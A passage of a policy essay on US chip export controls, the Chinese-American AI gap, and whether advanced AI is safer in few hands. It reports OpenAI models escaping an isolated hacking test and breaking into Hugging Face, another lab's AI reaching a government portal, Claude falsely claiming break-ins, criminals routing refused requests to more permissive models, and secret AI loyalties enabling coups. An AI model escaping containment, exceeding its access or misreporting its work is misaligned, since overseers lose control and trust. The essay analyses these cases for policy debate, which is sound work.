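Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that the effect of the November rule will vary by company, a more cautious view than the headlines about delays. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on Nvidia chips abroad, while others already combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. He calls 2027 "a critical year" that will show whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Chan expects the gap to widen at first, but adds in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could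 Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the change could make the Chinese industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the lag in late 2026 range from about four months to nine.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best open-weight models and leading closed ones | Just over four months |
| Institute for Progress, by October 2026 | Chinese and American capabilities overall | About 6.5 months |
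| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Six to seven months |
| Tom's Hardware, late 2026 | The two countries' models if distillation becomes harder | Up to nine months |

The estimates differ partly because of their dates. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of three to six months, but Mozilla published that estimate before the November rule and before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The nine-month figure is a projection.

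They also compare different models. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but China also has closed models, so the lag for open models is not the same as the lag for China. The size of the gap also depends on the test. In March 2026 the best Chinese model was only 2.7 per cent behind on a ranking based on which answers people prefer, where a fluent answer can win without solving anything difficult. A joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3 was significantly weaker at hacking than the newest American models. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though a recent change to the index's method had counted slightly against Chinese models.

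A lag given in months is usually the time since a leading model was as good as today's Chinese one. It does not predict how long China will need to reach today's American level. That could take longer if Moonshot starts releasing models a year apart. Comparisons of public models are also incomplete, because developers in both countries may have better models they have not released.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tried to separate the causes of the gap. In Heffernan's summary, it found that American developers had about 16 times as much computing power for training as Chinese developers, which by itself would give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation let Chinese developers recover roughly half of that lead. Sixteen times is four doublings, so if each doubling counted equally, it would be worth a little over three months. On these figures, stopping distillation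 completely would add about 6.5 months to the lead, as much as quadrupling the computing advantage. This is a rough model, but it may help explain why American companies now put so much effort into guarding their outputs.

### What past denials suggest

In the February 2026 study that found denial rarely succeeds, Goswami sorts past cases by two conditions: how tightly suppliers control production and how well they cooperate. Nuclear technology met both, and he rates those controls as the most effective. American companies dominated the supercomputer market, but Washington mostly acted alone in denying machines to India, so India could find other partners. Many countries joined the controls on biotechnology, but too many laboratories could make the materials. American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s met neither condition and failed, since any good programmer could write the software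 and other governments did not cooperate.

How well denial works also depends on the target. A country resists it best if it has strong research of its own and foreign suppliers willing to sell. India had both in its space programme, but in its nuclear programme it had the research and few willing suppliers. Pakistan got missiles and bombs by relying on China and North Korea, but gained little technical independence. Iraq in the 1980s had neither strong research nor willing suppliers, and Goswami counts the denial of its nuclear programme as a complete success. But he includes military intervention among the means, so export controls alone did not achieve it.

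In 2010 China imposed controls of its own, restricting exports to Japan of rare earths, metals used in electronics and magnets. China dominated production, but other suppliers did not join the restrictions. According to Goswami, Japan reduced its dependence on Chinese supply within five years through recycling, new materials and new suppliers.

Goswami expects the American chip controls to work well for three to five years. He thinks that China will make chips good enough for most civilian and military uses by 2030, and that it will be a more independent competitor within a decade. He expects controls on AI itself to fail faster because AI consists largely of software and published methods. He recommends that governments deny only a few critical technologies, act together, and limit controls on capable countries to five to seven years.

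Parts of this study are open to doubt. It draws heavily on India, a large country that eventually overcame most restrictions, and several of the thresholds in its decision charts are illustrative. It classes China's chip controls as one of the strongest kinds of denial in one passage and one of the more fragile kinds in another, because it leaves open how well the allies cooperate. Its claim that AI is mostly software also fits poorly with the reported delays at Moonshot, where machines are in short supply.

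Goswami's standard of failure should also reassure critics less than it seems to. He counts the denial of nuclear technology to India from 1974 to 2008 as a failure because India eventually mastered it, but that took decades and a great deal of money. A delay that long could decide a contest over AI. China is likely to need less time, but learning to make older chips would not close the gap if Nvidia kept improving.

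### If the controls fail, and if they work

If China develops its own chips within a few years, American controls will not have entrenched American dominance over it. Critics would have to give up the strongest version of their argument, though they could still object to the harm the attempt caused. Supporters would have a problem too, because controls that fail to keep a dangerous technology from China cannot protect anyone from that technology. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, write that democracies have only a "narrow window to pull ahead". If they are right, governments need a plan for after that window closes.

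If the controls hold China back for a long time, the critics' claim about the policy's effect becomes much stronger, as does the complaint of countries that have no dispute with the United States. Mint suggests that Chinese companies published their models partly because they were short of chips, and others with better hardware could run the models for customers. Controls aimed at China may therefore have given Kenya and Brazil more open-weight models at first. But if the controls now delay the next Kimi model by a year, Kenya and Brazil will also get it a year late.

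Short-lived controls could also entrench a lead in AI if such a lead grows by itself. The Institute for Progress estimates only the size of the lead, so its figures cannot show whether it does.

If the controls did hold the gap, that would strengthen the charge against the United States, but it wouldn't prove the policy unjust, since keeping a dangerous system from a hostile army might be worth an unequal result. The outcome of the chip war would change less for Kenya than either side implies, because Kenya could buy the chips under most of the rules so far and would still need money, electricity and engineers.

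## Is advanced AI safer when few hold it?

Even if export controls hold other countries back, they make the world safer only if advanced AI is less dangerous when fewer people have it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Some models now have capabilities that their developers have good reason to restrict. But the worst accidents happened at the few American companies that have the best models, and most of the documented misuse involved those companies' products.

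### What the newest models can do

The strongest evidence for restriction comes from hacking, which testers can measure fairly well. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing in 2023.

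One of the institute's tests simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, got about as far as an Anthropic model from November 2025, at a little over half the cost. Nobody defends the simulated network, so the test is a better guide to attacks on a neglected system than to attacks on a well-guarded bank.

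GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August. Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview on known flaws in the Chrome browser. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) add in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

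Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, but researchers at Epoch AI, which sells no models, also found GLM-5.3 capable. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how the model attacked six recent versions of the Firefox browser using about $1,000 of computing power. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developer had published but not yet delivered to users.

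An ability that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release in April was available in a free, downloadable model by August. The tests cannot measure how much harm will follow, because an attacker still has to find a victim and avoid detection, and defenders can use the same model to repair their software.

### A trial with laboratory novices

The evidence on biology is more limited. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 partly because of its biological abilities. Leading models had already outperformed experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge in 2025, but these tests cannot show whether a model would help an untrained person do laboratory work.

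*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Some were randomly assigned access to AI models, while the rest had only the ordinary internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

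The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant either. The best estimate from the pooled results was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI may instead have made success less likely.

This result is a reason to doubt that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about smaller effects, because only about nine people completed the main sequence and the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who might get more out of a model, and about people with years to practise. The models tested were about a year older than Mythos 5, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with models from 2026.

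### Who misuses AI, and who can see it

Most documented misuse involves closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about thirty companies and government bodies worldwide. Tangermann reports in *Hackers Told Claude They Were Just Conducting a Test* that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, by Anthropic's estimate, and that the group succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude also falsely reported breaking into systems, so people had to check its work.

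Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes many more cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The users included suspected state hackers, criminals and sellers of spyware. Five cases concerned biology, and some of the scientists involved worked in state-supported programmes. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* notes that Anthropic could not be certain what the research was for.

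One of the biology cases shows how little a single company's refusal may achieve. Anthropic blocked a request for help with research meant to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and banned the accounts behind it. The request had come through a service whose operators returned within days under new identities. They had also arranged for a competitor's more permissive model to receive anything that Claude refused.

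The same report gives some support to restricting the best models. Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse involved Anthropic models weaker than Fable and Mythos. But Mythos had few users, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only about two months when the reporting period ended, so criminals had little opportunity to misuse either.

These cases don't show that closed models are more dangerous than open ones, because Anthropic can see what its customers do. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that developers have much less insight into the use of open-weight models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, lists more than 8,000 under a search term for models whose refusals someone has removed. A criminal could easily find one, though the listing isn't evidence of how many have.

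An October 2026 case involved both kinds of model. A criminal group called CyberCartel used Claude, SpaceX's Grok and Moonshot's Kimi against banks and payment apps in Latin America, according to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*. The group stole passwords and customer data and got into some bank accounts. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* reports that the widely cited 400 institutions were targets, and that nobody has confirmed how many the group breached.

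*Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı*, a Turkish news report from DonanımHaber, explains that the group's system switched to Kimi when another model refused, and to attack code written in advance when Kimi also refused. It is unclear whether the group had downloaded Kimi or was using it online. Anthropic could cut off the group's access to Claude once it learned of the attacks, but nobody could have cut off access to a downloaded copy of Kimi. Claude's safeguards had not prevented the attacks, so the advantage of a closed model in this case was that its developer could respond.

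### Accidents at the leading laboratories

The most serious incidents of 2026 began inside the laboratories. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their safeguards and tried to isolate them from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for material to help them with the test. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted about four days, and that Hugging Face stopped it before OpenAI made contact. In another incident, an American laboratory's AI systems gained access to an Australian government portal.

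Neither incident required a terrorist, a rival state or a stolen model. A company can lose control of a model before anyone else has it, so keeping it in-house does not make it safe. Limiting advanced AI to a few holders is less reassuring if each holder is careless, and serious accidents at so few companies in one year suggest that the leading laboratories are not especially careful.

These incidents do not show that advanced AI would be safer with more holders, though. The leading laboratories have the most capable models, so one would expect the worst accidents there. If thirty laboratories had equally capable models, they would presumably run more tests like OpenAI's, and some would have weaker security.

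Hugging Face's investigation of the attack offers better evidence for wide access. The leading closed models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The chip company Nvidia cited this when it launched an alliance to promote open security tools. Amodei replied that open models could just as easily help attackers more than defenders, and that testing before release should determine whether a particular model raises the risk.

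It was only one case, and closed providers could reduce the problem by approving trusted investigators in advance. But as with DNA screening, a little-known organisation would find it harder to get approval than a company like Hugging Face.

### AI-enabled coups

Concentrating advanced AI in few hands is supposed to reduce misuse and accidents, but it may also make it more likely that the people who hold AI will use it to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could let a very small group take over a country, even an established democracy.

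A coup has always needed many helpers. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the state running, and engineers have to keep the power and telephones on. Some coups have failed because too many of these people refused. AI that surpassed the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, weapons development and hacking could replace many of them. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, lists three ways in which this could make a coup easier:

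- Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, so that nobody inside it would refuse an illegal order.
- Someone could give an AI system a secret loyalty that tests would probably miss. An army might then buy and rely on it.
- A few people could have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, leaving everyone else unable to resist.

Heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects would be best placed to attempt a coup, and concentration would put these same people in charge of AI. A company's leaders would also need electricity, data centres and physical protection, which a government could take away. A coup by a head of state is more worrying, because heads of state already command the police and the army. The argument is a forecast about systems more capable than those of 2026, and there is no record to test it against.

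If more people held advanced AI, more might attempt a coup, but each attempt would be less likely to succeed because the plotters would face rivals with similar AI. This protection requires several holders of roughly equal strength, but it doesn't require publishing model weights. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their frontier systems with multiple stakeholders and check those systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies.

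Their argument is therefore much stronger against one holder than against five. All five could be American, and they might protect Americans from a coup while giving Indonesia no say in how they used their systems.

### One Western project or several

Some proposals would go beyond concentrating AI in a few companies and merge the leading Western laboratories into one project, probably with heavy involvement by the American government. The project would try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) weigh the arguments.

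A single project might be easier to protect from spies, who would have fewer places to attack. It would also end the race between Western companies, which in the racing model makes each company less careful. But it would give whoever ran it enormous power, and it might slow useful innovation by removing competition.

If the merged project pulled far enough ahead, China might see less point in racing. But China might also take the merger as a sign that the United States was trying to dominate it, and speed up. A large government project could also be slow and bureaucratic, which would narrow the lead it was meant to protect.

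*Should there be just one western AGI project* concludes that it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They call their work a rough research note, so it does not refute the case for a merger. But it shows that people who take the danger from AI very seriously can still oppose concentrating its development in a single project.

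A possible compromise would let a single, closely watched project train the largest models, while several companies competed to turn them into products. This would prevent the project from charging monopoly prices or using its own AI to influence politics. The arrangement would work only if the people watching the project resisted pressure from the government that created it.

Both choices leave countries outside the West subject to decisions made elsewhere. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI would gradually become a world government in practice, if AI then improved quickly enough. Nobody in Brazil or Nigeria would have voted for that government. Present policy raises a milder version of this worry. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that access restrictions need scrutiny if governments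 can also use them as political leverage over companies.

### Countries that use frontier AI without making it

A related claim is that AI-enabled seizures of power would come first in countries that use frontier AI but do not produce it, because a developer's safeguards mostly follow the laws and politics of its own country. An American company could obey every American rule and still sell a foreign ruler AI that makes it possible to govern without loyal soldiers and officials. Anthropic's refusal to help the American military with mass domestic surveillance protected Americans, but the company made no equivalent promise to people elsewhere.

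Companies have done abroad what they could not easily do at home. The United Fruit Company's land holdings in Guatemala helped bring about the American-backed coup of 1954. More recently, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia track political opponents. Neither case involved using AI to seize power, and nobody can know where that would first happen. But these cases make it plausible that people in importing countries would be less protected than people in Washington or Beijing.

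Openness would not necessarily make Ugandan journalists safer. Anthropic's report on misuse describes surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents, which the company says it disrupted. A government that ran the same kind of system on an open-weight model would not have to worry about a foreign company cutting it off. The journalists might therefore prefer their government to depend on a supplier that can refuse such uses, but they have no say in whether it does.

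### Predicted and recorded harms

Dangerous abilities reach open-weight models some months after they appear at the frontier, so researchers can compare what people predicted would happen then with what did. Hacking offers the best comparison so far because GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview on some tests within five months.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects several predictions from April. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said it would be "an actual disaster" if the AI model Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread to less responsible actors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected the model to reveal unknown flaws in essentially all software to attackers.

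Lambert, who had argued against restricting open models, wrote in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight from the start. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month by then, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

The most serious of several flaws disclosed during what security specialists called "Black October" affected PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. Sundararajan explains in *Black October* that people had suspected such a flaw since 2004 but could not make an attack work. Researchers managed it with the help of frontier models. Details leaked before a fix was ready, and attempted attacks rose into the millions.

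The damage was smaller than you might expect from that number. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, and that the PHP Foundation knew of no successful attack by 24 October. Two days later, researchers reported that a group had taken over 24 firewalls in four countries, including two firewalls that belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports signs that these attackers used AI, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the attack itself.

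| Prediction in April 2026 | Record by early November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disaster if criminals or hostile states got a model like Mythos | No disaster that anyone has traced to an open-weight model |
| Possibly severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security | Emergency repairs, services offline as a precaution and some confirmed break-ins |
| Attackers with unknown flaws in essentially all software | Many more known flaws and millions of attempted attacks, but far fewer confirmed successes |

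The worst predictions have not come true so far, and open-weight models seem to have played little part in October's events. In its own tests, Hacktron found that frontier models could adapt the PHP attack to a new target within hours, while the open models it tried could not. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) concludes that open-weight models are not the only concern. A closed model can still lead to a crisis if the flaws it finds leak before anyone repairs them.

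But the record does not show that Mythos would have been harmless if Anthropic had published it in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic's partners had already used Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The outcome may have been mild because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. If so, it is evidence for delaying the release of such a model, but much weaker evidence for keeping one in few hands permanently, since the ability spread anyway.

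The record is also short and incomplete. GLM-5.3 had been available for less than three months, and a skilled spy may stay hidden in a network for longer than that. Even when investigators find a break-in, they often cannot tell which model the attacker used. At the end of October, Lambert still largely defended his view but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" understated the expensive adjustment to come.

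Security companies could improve the evidence on hacking by saying in each report whether they know which model the attackers used and, if so, whether it was open or closed. Both sides could also make their predictions precise before the next test. Barry estimates how far GLM-5.3 trailed the frontier in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If that lag holds, an open-weight model should match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, by about spring 2027. Those who expect a disaster could say how large it will be and how soon after the open-weight model's release it will come, and those who don't could say what would change their minds.

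Some researchers have started to do this for terrorism. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* offers nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI attack might happen. For biological weapons, though, waiting to see whether the predictions come true would be reckless, because a single attack could kill a great many people. It would be safer to learn more from a larger trial in which novices use current models and harmless organisms. No comparable experiment exists for coups, so the case against a single holder has to rest on argument and on what people with unchecked power have done before.
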